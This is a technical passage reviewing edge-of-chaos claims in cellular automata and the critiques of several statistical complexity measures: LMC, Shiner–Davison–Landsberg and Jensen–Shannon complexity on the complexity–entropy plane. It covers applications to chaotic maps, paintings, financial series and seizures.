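The claim about the edge of chaos was meant to cover far more than the logistic map. Much of the early research used cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update at once according to a fixed rule. An *elementary* cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a table of eight output bits, and there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. Rule 232, for example, gives each cell the majority value among itself and its two neighbours.

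Stephen Wolfram sorted the behaviour of such systems into four classes, which Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993) summarize in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*:

- *Class 1:* every starting row leads to the same fixed row, such as all zeros.
- *Class 2:* the row settles into a fixed pattern or a short cycle, and the starting row determines which.
- *Class 3:* some starting rows lead to apparently unpredictable behaviour.
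- *Class 4:* some starting rows produce complicated local structures, which can last a long time.

Wolfram speculated that every Class 4 rule can act as a general-purpose computer. Matthew Cook later proved this for rule 110. Mitchell and colleagues point out that Wolfram gave no exact definition of Class 4, which makes the general conjecture impossible to verify.

Christopher Langton wanted a single number that would predict a rule's behaviour. His parameter $\lambda$ is the fraction of entries in the rule table that give a state other than a chosen "quiescent" one. With two states, 0 and 1, and 0 as the quiescent state, $\lambda$ is the fraction of ones among the outputs. Rule 232 has four ones in eight entries, so its $\lambda$ is 0.5.

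Langton sampled two-dimensional automata at increasing values of $\lambda$. On average, their behaviour went from fixed patterns to cycles, then to long-lived complicated patterns and finally to chaos. The automata took longest to settle down near the change to chaos. Langton compared this change to a solid becoming fluid and proposed that automata capable of complex computation would mostly be found near it. Computation has to store information and send it from place to place, but a frozen pattern can't send information and a chaotic one soon scrambles whatever it stores.

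However, Mitchell and colleagues note that individual rules with the same $\lambda$ often behaved very differently, and that the averages showed no sharp transition for automata with few states. Langton also did not test whether the sampled rules near the transition could compute anything.

### Packard's experiment and its re-examination

Norman Packard supplied such a test in 1988. A cellular automaton had to decide whether its starting row had more ones than zeros. If it did, every cell should end up as 1, and otherwise as 0. This is hard because each cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of three neighbours on either side, while the answer depends on the whole row.

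A rule for seven-cell neighbourhoods has 128 output bits. Packard searched for rules that did the task well using a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It scored a population of random rules, discarded the worst and replaced them by recombining and mutating the others. The first generation was spread evenly over all values of $\lambda$. After 100 generations, the rules had gathered around 0.23 and 0.83, close to the two regions where he had found the transition between order and chaos. Packard concluded that evolution tends to select rules near the edge of chaos when the rules have to perform complex computations.

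Mitchell and colleagues ran a similar experiment and got a different result. They used populations of 100 rules and rows of 149 cells, and scored each rule by the fraction of cells that ended up correct over 300 random starting rows. After 30 runs of 100 generations, most of the rules had $\lambda$ close to 0.43 or 0.57. Only 5 of the 3,000 final rules were in the transition regions, compared with about two thirds of Packard's.

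Good rules should have $\lambda$ near one half because the task is symmetric. Swapping all the ones and zeros in the starting row should swap the answer. A rule whose table is mostly zeros will reduce the number of ones in some rows that start with a small majority of ones, and may turn that majority into a minority. The best rule tested, which Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin had invented for another purpose, has $\lambda$ of exactly one half. It scored about 0.98, and no evolved rule scored above 0.95.

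Random changes during the search also tend to move rules towards an equal mix of ones and zeros, because far more 128-bit tables have about 64 ones than have 30 or 100. When Mitchell and colleagues turned selection off, the populations still gathered around that mix within about ten generations.

Selection then split the rules into two groups, for a reason unrelated to chaos. Most successful rules detected a large block of ones and spread it across the row, or did the same with zeros. A rule that spreads ones must not create such blocks by accident, so a table that slightly favours zeros helps. The fraction of ones in the table settled near 0.43 for these rules and near 0.57 for those that spread zeros.

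Mitchell and colleagues could not obtain all of Packard's settings, so they could only guess why their results differed from his. They suspected that Packard's experiment had additional sources of randomness, including a higher mutation rate and regular injections of new random rules. They accept that computation can be connected with transitions to chaos, and cite the logistic map as an example. But they show that the main experimental evidence for Langton's hypothesis was unsound, and that the best value of $\lambda$ depends on the task.

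### Complexity–entropy diagrams

The experiments with $\lambda$ tested whether automata near the transition compute better. A more direct test for a universal peak is to plot a measure of structure against a measure of randomness for many systems. Feldman and colleagues did this in 2008, plotting excess entropy against entropy rate. If complexity always peaked between order and randomness, every diagram would have a hump in the middle.

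| Family of systems | Shape of the diagram |
|---|---|
| Logistic map | Dense cloud of points, with no upper limit at zero entropy rate |
| Tent map | Jagged curve that falls roughly as $-\log_2 h$ |
| One-dimensional Ising model, neighbours tending to oppose each other | Separate tips at zero entropy rate, for cycles of period 1 to 4, which widen and merge as randomness grows |
| Two-dimensional Ising model, neighbours tending to align | Single rounded hump, near an entropy rate of 0.57 |
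| Cellular automata with five-cell neighbourhoods | Scattered points with no hump, whose highest values fall as randomness grows |
| Random Markov chains that depend on the last two symbols | Points spread below a straight line that falls from 2 bits to 0 |
| Epsilon-machines with up to five states | Vertical towers of points, with the same greatest height from an entropy rate of 0 to 0.8 |

Only the two-dimensional Ising model with aligning neighbours shows the hump that the popular claim predicts. The hump occurs near the temperature at which large-scale alignment breaks down.

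Earlier studies of cellular automata had also found a hump, which Feldman and colleagues attribute to the studies' measurements and sampling. Researchers measured randomness from single cells and structure from pairs of cells, which limits the combinations of the two that can appear on a diagram. They also increased $\lambda$ gradually instead of sampling evenly from all the rules, which over-represented complex rules. When Feldman and colleagues chose 1,000 rules at random from about 4.3 billion and measured much longer blocks of cells, the hump disappeared.

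The choice of sample matters even for systems of the same type. The one-dimensional Ising models in the table are a special case of the Markov chains three rows below them, and the same straight line limits both. But one diagram has separate tips and the other is a filled area, because varying temperatures and couplings produces a different sample of processes than varying the transition probabilities directly. A peak in such a diagram may therefore reflect the choice of examples.

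The epsilon-machines conflict most directly with the idea of a peak. Their highest scores form a flat line because of the five-step cycles mentioned earlier, which keep their full excess entropy even when some steps are random. In Feldman and colleagues' formula, a cycle of $p$ steps, $b$ of which emit a fair random bit, has

$$E = \log_2 p, \qquad h = \frac{b}{p}$$

A sequence of fair coin tosses in which every 1,024th symbol is fixed at 1 fits this formula. Its entropy rate is 0.999 bits per symbol and its excess entropy is 10 bits, the most that any process with 1,024 causal states can have. The copier with 49 percent errors had low excess entropy, but this almost random sequence has as much as a perfectly ordered cycle of the same length. A person would need to know only the length of the cycle and the position of the fixed symbol to produce it.

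### Language models trained on automata

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) revived the idea of an edge of chaos in machine learning in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*. They trained separate copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, each to predict the behaviour of a different elementary cellular automaton rule. They then froze the main part of each model, retrained its input and output layers, and tested it on pattern puzzles and on predicting chess moves.

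Models trained on more complex automata generally did better. Zhang and colleagues measured complexity mainly with the Lempel–Ziv estimate, which had a correlation with performance of 0.73 on easy puzzles, 0.39 on hard ones and 0.44 on chess. On average, models trained on Class 3 and Class 4 rules learned the puzzles faster than those trained on Class 1 and Class 2 rules, and Class 4 did best at chess. Zhang and colleagues concluded that there is a "sweet spot" of complexity at the edge of chaos.

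Lempel–Ziv complexity is highest for random data, so the correlations alone would suggest that more randomness is always better. The evidence that performance falls at the highest complexity comes mainly from a few chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150, whose models did worse on hard puzzles and chess. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these rules may be too random to predict, but a cellular automaton has no randomness after its starting row. Rule 150 makes a cell 1 if the cell and its two neighbors contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Such a rule has structure, but it may be hard for a neural network to learn, which would be a different explanation for the worse results. The paper also cites an experiment as evidence that rules near the edge of chaos are more capable, but Mitchell and colleagues, who ran it, found the reverse.

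A related experiment suggests that the best level of complexity depends on the purpose. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) briefly trained language models on automata before training them on ordinary text or code. Each automaton was a 12-by-12 grid of cells with ten possible states, updated by a small random neural network. Models given 164 million tokens (units of data) from automata later did better on web text than models given 1.6 billion extra tokens of natural-language text.

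Lee and colleagues then sorted the automata by how much the program gzip could compress their output. For models that went on to learn computer code, the best automata had output that compressed to between 30 and 40 percent of its original size. For models that went on to learn web text, the best were the least compressible group, whose output stayed above 50 percent. The code itself compressed to 32 percent and the web text to between 60 and 70 percent, so in both cases the more useful automata were closer to the target data in compressibility.

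This experiment used different automata and training from the 2024 one, so it was not a repeat, and noise also gets the highest gzip scores. For web text, the best group was at the top of the range, so the result doesn't show where the benefit would start to decline. But the best level of complexity differed between the two targets, much as Mitchell and colleagues had found that the best values of $\lambda$ depend on the task.

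## Entropy times disequilibrium: the López-Ruiz–Mancini–Calbet measure

The measure that López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet proposed in 1995 can be computed from just a list of probabilities, whereas finding a process's causal states or excess entropy takes long records of its output. Physicists usually call it the LMC measure. Some also call it "statistical complexity", although it does not involve causal states.

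### The formula

For $N$ possible outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, the measure is

$$C = H \cdot D, \qquad D = \sum_i \left(p_i - \frac{1}{N}\right)^2$$

$H$ is the Shannon entropy. $D$, the *disequilibrium*, is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities $p_i$ and $1/N$, the probability of each outcome in a uniform distribution. Expanding the square gives $D = \sum p_i^2 - 1/N$. The sum $\sum p_i^2$ is the chance that two independent draws give the same outcome, so $D$ is how much this chance exceeds its value under a uniform distribution.

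For a perfect crystal, two independently drawn states are almost always the same, so $D$ is close to its maximum and $H$ is close to zero. For an ideal gas, $H$ is at its maximum and $D$ is zero. The product $HD$ is therefore close to zero for the crystal and exactly zero for the gas.

Most users divide $H$ by $\log N$ so that it runs from 0 to 1. López-Ruiz and colleagues calculate that, with two outcomes, the score then peaks at about 0.15, when the probabilities are 0.11 and 0.89. With three or more outcomes, distributions with the same entropy can have different LMC scores.

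### One fixed picture and random static

Calbet and López-Ruiz, in *Tendency towards Maximum Complexity in a Non-equilibrium Isolated System*, worked out which distribution scores highest. For a given entropy, the best distribution is the one with the largest $D$. Every probability $f$ in it has to satisfy the same equation,

$$f + \alpha \ln f + \beta = 0$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. This equation has at most two solutions, so the distribution contains at most two different probabilities. $D$ is largest when a single outcome has the higher one and all the others share the remainder equally.

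Let $f$ now stand for the probability of the favoured outcome. When $N$ is very large, the other outcomes occur a fraction $1-f$ of the time and each carries nearly the full $\log N$ of surprise. The entropy divided by $\log N$ is therefore close to $1-f$. The disequilibrium is close to $f^2$, because each of the other outcomes adds almost nothing to it. This gives

$$C \approx (1-f)\,f^2$$

The slope of this function is $2f - 3f^2$, which is zero at $f = 2/3$, so the highest score is $1/3 \times 4/9 = 4/27$, or about 0.148. Anteneodo and Plastino had found the same values numerically in 1996. López-Ruiz, in *Shannon information, LMC complexity and Rényi entropies*, calls the distribution "Rey-Pueblo", Spanish for king and people.

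A screen with a million black-or-white pixels can show $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ different pictures. If it shows one fixed picture two-thirds of the time and otherwise tosses a coin for every pixel, it has practically the highest score possible. The fixed picture can be a rainforest or a blank white rectangle, because the formula contains only probabilities. By contrast, a two-hour film with no repeated frames, played in a loop on the same screen, scores about one ten-billionth. Its entropy is very low because its 172,800 equally likely frames are a tiny fraction of the possible pictures, and the chance that two random draws give the same frame is also very low.

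A short description specifies this optimum, and a stored picture and a random number generator can produce it. It also closely resembles the distribution that maximizes the variance of surprise. The LMC measure can be gamed in the same way, by overwriting random entries in a record of noise with a single value. With 1,000 possible values, overwriting about 70 percent of the entries gives the highest score, about 0.19.

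Under the original formula, two independent systems, such as a crystal and a gas, can each score zero alone but more than zero as a pair. Plastino and Wedemann (2025) point this out in *Possible dynamical paths towards the constrained optimization, and other fundamental aspects*, and argue that no sensible measure should allow it. For example, a fair coin and a lamp that is always off have four conceivable joint states, two with probability 1/2 and two with probability 0. The pair's entropy is half the maximum and its disequilibrium is 0.25, so it scores 0.125, which is more than half the highest score possible with four outcomes.

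### Feldman and Crutchfield's objections

Physicists expect a quantity either to grow in proportion to a system's size, as entropy does, or to stay the same, as temperature does. Feldman and Crutchfield's first objection, in their 1998 critique, was that the product of $H$ and $D$ does neither. For a block of $L$ symbols, $H$ eventually grows in proportion to $L$, but $D$ can never exceed 1.

In most familiar cases, $D$ shrinks to zero. Feldman and Crutchfield prove this for every *regular* Markov chain, meaning a source with finite memory that can get from any state to any other in some fixed number of steps. $D$ shrinks because two independent copies of such a source become less likely to produce identical blocks as the blocks get longer. For the source that repeats its last symbol nine times in ten, each additional symbol multiplies the chance of a match by 0.82. The score, computed without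 dividing the entropy by its maximum, falls from 0.43 for blocks of 10 symbols to 0.00000007 for blocks of 100.

The score is therefore zero, in the limit of large systems, for all one-dimensional chains of magnets with short-range interactions of finite strength, although their structure changes considerably with temperature and coupling. It is also zero for the copier that makes 1 percent errors, which has 1,000 bits of statistical complexity. This result does not apply to the optimum, because no regular Markov chain can produce it. A source would need unlimited memory to give one infinitely long sequence a probability of 2/3 and spread the rest evenly.

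Independent biased coins are another awkward case. They have no structure in common, so Feldman and Crutchfield think their complexity should be zero, or else should at least double when the number of coins doubles. For $L$ coins that land heads with probability $p$, the formula gives

$$C = L\,H(p)\left[(1-2p+2p^2)^L - 2^{-L}\right]$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of one coin. For coins that land heads nine times in ten, the scores are as follows:

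| Number of coins | LMC score (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.001 |

The table shows that six coins score only a third more than three, and that the score falls after six. This contradicts a claim in *Defining Complexity*, Perakh's partial defence of the measure. Perakh accepts that the measure isn't proportional to size but doubts that this is serious, arguing that it still increases with size.

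Feldman and Crutchfield also object that the measure is zero for every periodic sequence, so it can't distinguish a constant sequence from a long cycle. In the limit of long blocks, this is true if one divides the entropy by its maximum. Otherwise, a cycle of period $P$ scores $(\log_2 P)/P$, which is hardly better, because beyond period 3, cycles that require more memory score lower. The score is 0 for a constant sequence, 0.5 for period 2 and 0.53 for period 3, but only 0.01 for period 1,024.

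### A repair that leaves only the entropy rate

Feldman and Crutchfield tried to repair the measure by replacing $D$ with a distance from uniformity that grows with the system. They chose the relative information, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a block of $L$ binary symbols, it is simply the maximum entropy minus the actual entropy, $L - H(L)$. Both factors now grow in proportion to $L$, so they divided the product by $L^2$ and took the limit for long blocks:

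$$\frac{H(L)\,[L - H(L)]}{L^2} \;\to\; h(1-h)$$

Feldman and Crutchfield call the result "over-universal" because it depends only on the entropy rate $h$. A set of magnets that don't interact can therefore score the same as a set at the critical point, where correlations extend over any distance.

Two sources with an entropy rate of 0.47 bits show the same problem. One is a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, and the other repeats its last symbol 90 percent of the time. The coin has no memory and the other source has 0.53 bits of excess entropy, but both score 0.25 on the repaired measure, which is almost the maximum. A coin that lands heads 11 percent of the time reaches the maximum, so the measure is still easy to maximize, now with a source that has no structure.

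Perakh suggests that other distances, from the Rényi family of information measures, might avoid this triviality. Perakh also argues that only applications can settle how useful the measure is, which is reasonable for a diagnostic tool. But success in applications wouldn't change which distribution scores highest.

### The Shiner–Davison–Landsberg dispute

In 1999 the physicists Shiner, Davison and Landsberg proposed a measure that multiplies disorder by order directly:

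$$\Gamma_{\alpha\beta} = \Delta^{\alpha}(1-\Delta)^{\beta}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{S}{S_{\max}}$$

$S$ is the entropy and $S_{\max}$ its maximum, so $\Delta$ measures disorder. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable. When both equal 1, the formula matches Feldman and Crutchfield's repaired measure, except that it can use the entropy of any distribution instead of the entropy rate.

Crutchfield, Feldman and Shalizi (1999), in *Comment on "Simple Measure for Complexity"*, repeated the over-universality objection and added one about equilibrium. They took $S_{\max}$ to be the entropy a system has at equilibrium, which would make the score zero for everything at equilibrium, including liquid crystals, and Ising magnets at any temperature, even though these are organized very differently. Pumping energy into a set of magnets that don't interact would raise the score above zero without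 creating any pattern.

Shiner, Davison and Landsberg replied in *Response to Comments on "Simple Measure for Complexity"* that $S_{\max}$ need not be the equilibrium entropy and that the right choice depends on the question. For a chain of interacting magnets, one can compare the entropy with that of a completely random chain. To find out how much order the interactions cause, one can instead compare it with the entropy of non-interacting magnets that have the same overall magnetization. They said the pumped magnets should score zero, because the proper comparison is with an equilibrium set that has the same magnetization and therefore the same entropy.

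The reply answers the objection about equilibrium but makes the score depend on a choice by the analyst. It doesn't remove the over-universality. Shiner and colleagues agree that $\Gamma$ always depends in the same way on the disorder used to calculate it, though they call the point superficial. They note correctly that the relation can vary if one plots $\Gamma$ against a different measure of disorder, but any two systems with the same $\Delta$ still have the same score.

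The exponents don't help either. The score peaks at $\Delta = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, so choosing them means deciding in advance how much disorder counts as most complex. In *Comment on the Shiner-Davison-Landsberg Measure*, Stoop, Kern and colleagues (2005) trace the problem to the formula's use of only two points from a curve that describes how a chaotic system's behaviour fluctuates. Two systems can share those points even if one alternates between calm stretches and sudden bursts, which makes it much harder to predict. Stoop and colleagues proposed combining order and disorder along the entire curve instead, but they left open how useful the result would be.

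Shiner and colleagues' best argument is that their measure needs much less information than excess entropy or statistical complexity. They don't claim that it captures everything people mean by complexity. They have "only a limited interest in terminology" and suggest that anyone who dislikes the word "complexity" should call the formula something else.

### Interacting and continuous systems

In *Statistical Measures of Complexity for Strongly Interacting Systems*, Sole and Luque tested whether the LMC measure could detect critical points, where they expected the most structure. In a 40-by-40 Ising model, the score calculated from single magnets peaked at the critical temperature but fell almost to zero just above it, although neighbouring magnets were still correlated. Using the joint probabilities of two neighbours kept the peak and made the decline more gradual, which better matched the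 remaining correlation.

The measure then failed to peak at the critical point of random Boolean networks, in which each unit switches on or off according to a random rule with inputs from a few other units. For 250 units with three inputs each, the theoretical critical point is where the rules give one of the two outputs 79 percent of the time, but both the one-unit and two-unit versions of the LMC score peaked at about 69 percent. Sole and Luque explain that the percentage of rule outputs with the same value largely determines how often units are on, and so strongly affects both $H$ and $D$, whatever the correlations between units.

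They got better results by dropping the entropy and measuring how far pairs of units are from being independent:

$$D^I = \sum_{i,j}(p_{ij} - p_i\,p_j)^2$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that one unit is in state $i$ and the other in state $j$. This quantity peaked at the critical point in both models, and it is zero for independent coins, however biased they are. It detects correlation better, but its maximum is just as easy to reach. For two units the maximum is 0.25, which a fair coin and an exact copy of it reach.

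For continuous quantities such as position or speed, Catalán, Garay and López-Ruiz (2002), in *Features of the Extension of a Statistical Measure of Complexity*, examined a version that replaces $H$ with $e^H$. Changing the units of measurement doesn't affect this version, whereas it does affect a direct extension of the original formula. Plastino and Wedemann recommend using it for discrete outcomes too:

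$$C = e^{H}\sum_i p_i^2$$

The lowest value is 1, and every distribution that is uniform over some set of outcomes has this value. The score of two independent systems is the product of their separate scores, so the coin and the lamp together now score 1, as each does alone. Feldman and Crutchfield asked what the measure measures, and Plastino and Wedemann answer that it measures how uneven the probabilities are among the outcomes that can occur.

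This makes the formula more coherent but the optimum stranger. For a given entropy, the best distribution still has one favoured outcome, with all the others equally likely. With very many outcomes, the score is roughly $f^2 N^{1-f}$, which peaks near $f = 2/\ln N$ and grows without limit as $N$ increases. For the million-pixel screen, the best $f$ is about three in a million. At 25 frames a second, the highest-scoring screen would show static almost continuously and the fixed picture about once every four hours.

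Calbet and López-Ruiz found a tendency towards maximum complexity in a simulation of a simplified, isolated gas that starts out of equilibrium and whose particles can move in only four directions. As its entropy rose, the gas approached the highest LMC score possible for its current entropy. But the score itself falls to zero as the gas reaches equilibrium. In the maximum-complexity states that the gas approaches, particles favour one direction and are split equally among the other three. Nothing lifelike happens in this gas, although Calbet and López-Ruiz mention life as the clearest example of order arising while total entropy increases.

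### Use as a diagnostic tool

Researchers have applied the LMC measure and its variants to DNA, earthquake magnitudes, brain recordings, molecules and planetary systems. One variant uses ordinal patterns, the rank order of successive values. Plastino and Wedemann consider some of the results from these applications valuable but say the reasons for these successes are "still poorly understood".

Just below $r = 3.8284$, the logistic map produces long, nearly periodic stretches interrupted by irregular bursts, and above that value it settles into a cycle of period three. López-Ruiz and colleagues calculated the score from the frequencies of short strings of symbols and found that it rose rapidly as $r$ approached the transition from below, then dropped sharply. The score is probably high near the transition because the periodic stretches give a few strings most of the probability and the bursts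 spread the rest over many others, as in the example of the screen with a fixed picture and static. The measure is therefore well suited to detecting this kind of change. *Statistical Complexity and Fisher-Shannon Information*, a 2012 review chapter, reports similar successes with coupled logistic maps and with cellular automata that become synchronized.

However, a high score does not show that a system has much structure. In *Failure of LMC statistical complexity in identifying structural order*, Zamora (2025) simulated a 15-by-15 grid of magnetic dipoles, free to point in any direction in a plane. They started in random directions and gradually aligned at a temperature near zero. In the run Zamora examined, the score rose during the first 200 steps as the dipoles formed vortices, swirling patterns that only particular arrangements can produce. It stayed roughly level until about step 4,300,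 then rose sharply as the vortices disappeared. The score peaked at step 7,500, when the dipoles were nearly aligned and almost no structure remained.

Zamora calculated the score from the distribution of the dipoles' angles, not their positions, so moving the dipoles to random places on the grid would destroy every vortex but leave the score unchanged. In Zamora's view, the score is useful only for comparing states of the same system, because entropy and disequilibrium are divided by their maximum values. Zamora still finds the score's rate of change informative, because it was high both when structure formed and when it broke down. A sudden change in the score is therefore a reason to look more closely at a system, but in this run only the pictures of the dipoles showed that the jump after step 4,300 marked the loss of the vortices.

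## The complexity–entropy plane and what it ranks highest in real data

Moving Zamora's dipoles around the grid would not have changed their LMC score. Similarly, shuffling a recording of a heartbeat doesn't change a score based only on how often each value occurs. In 2002 Christoph Bandt and Bernd Pompe proposed instead counting how often each ordering of neighbouring values occurs. Physicists later combined this method with a revised LMC formula, and the combination is now a popular tool for analysing real data.

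### From a series of numbers to a score

Pessa and Ribeiro (2021) demonstrate their software, *ordpy*, with the series 4, 7, 9, 10, 6, 11, 3, which is short enough to work through by hand.

1. *Cut the series into overlapping windows.* With a window length of three, there are five: (4, 7, 9), (7, 9, 10), (9, 10, 6), (10, 6, 11) and (6, 11, 3).
2. *Replace each window by the order of its values.* The first two are low-middle-high. The third and fifth are middle-high-low, and the fourth is middle-low-high. These orders are called *ordinal patterns*.
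3. *Count the patterns.* Three values can occur in six orders. Here two patterns have a frequency of 2/5, one has 1/5 and three never occur.
4. *Calculate the entropy.* It is 1.52 bits, and the maximum for six patterns is 2.58. Dividing the first by the second gives the normalized *permutation entropy*, $H = 0.59$.
5. *Multiply by the distance from uniform.* The distance is 0.49 of its maximum, so the complexity is $C = 0.59 \times 0.49 = 0.29$.

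The distance in the last step is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For the pattern frequencies $P$ and the uniform distribution $U$, it is

$$D = S(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,S(P) + S(U)\,], \qquad C = H\,\frac{D}{D_{\max}}$$

where $S$ is the Shannon entropy, $M$ is the average of $P$ and $U$, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest value that $D$ can take. Suppose someone picks $P$ or $U$ with equal probability and draws one pattern from it. The divergence is the average information that the pattern gives about which distribution it came from. Users often call $C$ "statistical complexity", as some do the LMC measure, but *Jensen–Shannon complexity* is a clearer name.

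In *Distances in Probability Space and the Statistical Complexity Setup*, Kowalski, Martín and colleagues (2011) explain why this distance replaced the squared differences in the LMC formula. The squared difference is the same for a change from 1 to 2 percent as for a change from 50 to 51 percent, although the first is much easier to detect in a sample. The new version was also meant to answer some of Feldman and Crutchfield's objections, for instance by giving different scores to cycles of different lengths.

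### The upper and lower curves

The *complexity–entropy plane* has $H$ on the horizontal axis and $C$ on the vertical axis. Distributions with the same entropy can have different complexities, but only within limits. These limits form two curves that meet at perfect order, $(0, 0)$, and at complete randomness, $(1, 0)$. *Generalized statistical complexity measures* (Martin, Plastino and Rosso, 2006) proves several theorems about them.

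On the upper curve, one or more patterns are equally common, at most one other is rarer, and the rest are absent. On the lower curve, one pattern is more common than the others, which are equally common. For the original measure, López-Ruiz and colleagues found the reverse, that a single favoured outcome gives the highest score at each entropy. With 24 patterns and an entropy of 0.44, four equally common patterns have a Jensen–Shannon complexity of 0.33, while one favoured pattern and 23 equally common ones have a complexity of 0.21.

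If $k$ of the $N$ possible patterns are equally common and the others never occur, the formula becomes

$$C = \frac{\ln k}{\ln N}\cdot\frac{g(k/N)}{g(1/N)}, \qquad g(x) = \ln 2 + \frac{x}{2}\ln x - \frac{1+x}{2}\ln(1+x)$$

Windows of six values have 720 possible patterns. The score is highest when 74 of them are equally common and the rest never occur, with $H = 0.65$ and $C = 0.497$. The formula for this case contains only the number of patterns, so any 74 give the same score.

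### Chaotic maps near the top

Rosso, Larrondo and colleagues (2007) introduced the plane in *Distinguishing Noise from Chaos* to separate chaotic signals from noise. A chaotic system follows an exact rule and noise does not, but both can produce jagged records with similar spectra. For each system, they generated ten series of 32,768 values and used windows of six values.

| Source | Permutation entropy | Jensen–Shannon complexity |
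|---|---|---|
| Chaotic maps, including the logistic map at $r = 4$ | 0.45 to 0.7 | Near the upper curve |
| Noise that is stronger at low frequencies | 0.45 to 1 | About midway between the curves |
| Ordinary Brownian motion (a random walk) | About 0.9 | About 0.18 |
| Fractional Gaussian noise (correlated steps) | 0.97 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| White noise (independent values) | About 1 | About 0 |

The chaotic group also included the Hénon map and the skew tent map, which can each be written in a line or two. Schuster maps, which alternate between calm stretches and chaotic bursts, scored a little lower than the other chaotic maps but still well above noise.

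Chaotic maps score high because their rules make most patterns impossible. In the logistic map at $r = 4$, a value below 3/4 is always followed by a higher one, and a value above 3/4 by one below 3/4. A fall is therefore always followed by a rise, so three values in a row can never be in descending order. Far more patterns are impossible in longer windows. Rosso, Carpi and colleagues (2011), in *Causality and the Entropy-Complexity Plane*, found that 645 of the 720 patterns of six values never appeared in a series of 100,000 values.

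That leaves 75 patterns, one more than the ideal number. They are not equally common, but the map's complexity is still close to the maximum possible. Its formula fits on one line, and at this setting each new value takes only two multiplications and a subtraction.

When Rosso and colleagues added noise to the map's output, its position moved towards the random corner but stayed close to the upper curve. This is useful in a diagnostic tool because real measurements always contain some noise, and the rule can still be detected despite it.

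### What ranks high among paintings

The method also works on images, with small blocks of pixels in place of windows. In *History of art paintings through the lens of entropy and complexity*, Sigaki, Perc and Ribeiro (2018) applied it to 137,364 digital images, mainly of paintings, from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. The works were by 2,391 artists and dated from 1031 to 2016. The researchers converted each image to greyscale and counted how often each of the 24 possible orders of brightness occurred in blocks of two by two pixels.

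Among the 92 styles with more than 100 works, Minimalism, Hard Edge Painting and Color Field Painting had some of the highest complexities and lowest entropies. These styles use a few simple shapes with sharp borders. Impressionism, Pointillism and Fauvism were at the other extreme, because small or blurred brushstrokes produce a more even mix of patterns. Art made after 1950 was on average more regular than earlier art.

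Pessa and Ribeiro placed three paintings on the plane. Ad Reinhardt's *Blue*, a composition of squares, had high complexity and low entropy. Jackson Pollock's *Lavender Mist*, covered in dripped paint, had low complexity and high entropy. Tarsila do Amaral's *Abaporu* fell between them.

*Disc-Cover Complexity Trends in Music Illustrations from Sinatra to Swift* (2025), which used the plane to study album covers, notes that a solid white image and random noise would both have complexity near zero. But the styles in Sigaki and colleagues' study lie mostly where complexity falls as entropy rises, so a high complexity score among them mainly indicates local order.

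The ranking doesn't follow what people value in art. Impressionism is among the best-loved styles but has one of the lowest scores. The scores are based on the order of brightness in neighbouring pixels, which isn't why someone would prefer Reinhardt to Monet. Price is a rough measure of value, and *Two-by-two ordinal patterns in art paintings* (Tarozo, Pessa and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of contemporary paintings sold at auction in which visual features helped only marginally to predict prices.

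The highest possible score for these blocks is 0.354, reached when only six of the 24 patterns occur, all equally often. A simple wallpaper can do this with a repeating tile of six shades of grey, numbered from 1 (darkest) to 6 (lightest), with 1, 5, 3 in the top row and 2, 4, 6 in the bottom row. A two-by-two block can take six positions relative to the tile, and each position gives a different pattern, so the six patterns are equally common. No painting can therefore score higher than this wallpaper.

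### Prices, seizures and other signals

Financial researchers often use a random walk as a simple model of the logarithm of a price. Taking logarithms doesn't affect the order of the values, so the prices would have the same complexity as Brownian motion, about 0.18 with windows of six. The daily changes would be white noise, with a complexity of about zero. Both series contain the same information, since adding up the changes recovers the prices. An analyst can therefore raise the score from about 0 to 0.18 by analysing prices instead of changes.

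Some real markets may be less random than this model. Rosso and colleagues describe studies by Zanin and by Zunino and others that interpreted patterns missing from financial series as evidence of deterministic forces in the medium and long term. Rosso and colleagues call such results somewhat incomplete because earlier tests had covered only uncorrelated noise. Correlated noise can also lack many patterns in a record of limited length, so missing patterns alone aren't enough to show that a market follows a deterministic rule.

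In medicine and engineering, a move towards high complexity can be a bad sign. *System Identification near a Hopf Bifurcation via the Noise-Induced Dynamics* (2021) describes earlier research in which permutation entropy fell well before an epileptic seizure and at the onset of thermoacoustic instability, a dangerous vibration in combustion systems. For signals near the random corner of the plane, a fall in entropy usually raises the complexity score. A brain approaching a seizure may therefore score higher than a healthy one, although the score doesn't depend on entropy alone.

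*Morphological complexity of NGC 628* (2026) applies the complexity–entropy plane to images of a galaxy, and *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conway's Game of Life in the Entropy–Complexity Plane* (2026) applies it to a cellular automaton.

### Window length, short records and ties

The score depends heavily on the length of the windows. With windows of two, the series of seven numbers has four rises and two falls, which gives an entropy of 0.92 and a complexity of 0.06, instead of the 0.59 and 0.29 it has with windows of three. The exact pattern frequencies that Pessa and Ribeiro list for windows of three give Brownian motion a complexity of 0.03, compared with 0.18 for windows of six. The logistic map at $r = 4$ has a complexity of 0.17 with windows of three, about the same as Brownian motion with windows of six.

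Rosso and colleagues note that the entropy and complexity of any chaotic system both tend to zero as the windows get longer, because the number of possible patterns grows much faster than the number the system produces. Bandt and Pompe recommended window lengths from three to seven for practical use. Scores are comparable only if they use the same length.

Short records make noise look complex. The seven numbers scored 0.290 with windows of three, out of a possible 0.291, only because five windows can't cover six patterns evenly. The same happens with longer windows. A record of 79 random numbers has 74 windows of six, and most of them will have different patterns. The record will look like 74 equally common patterns with the other 646 missing, which is almost exactly the distribution that scores highest.

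*Exploring Complexity Measures for Analysis of Solar Wind Structures and Streams* (2025) gives one test to guard against this error. A series should have more than ten times as many values as there are possible patterns, which means more than 7,200 values for windows of six. The 2007 study easily passes this test.

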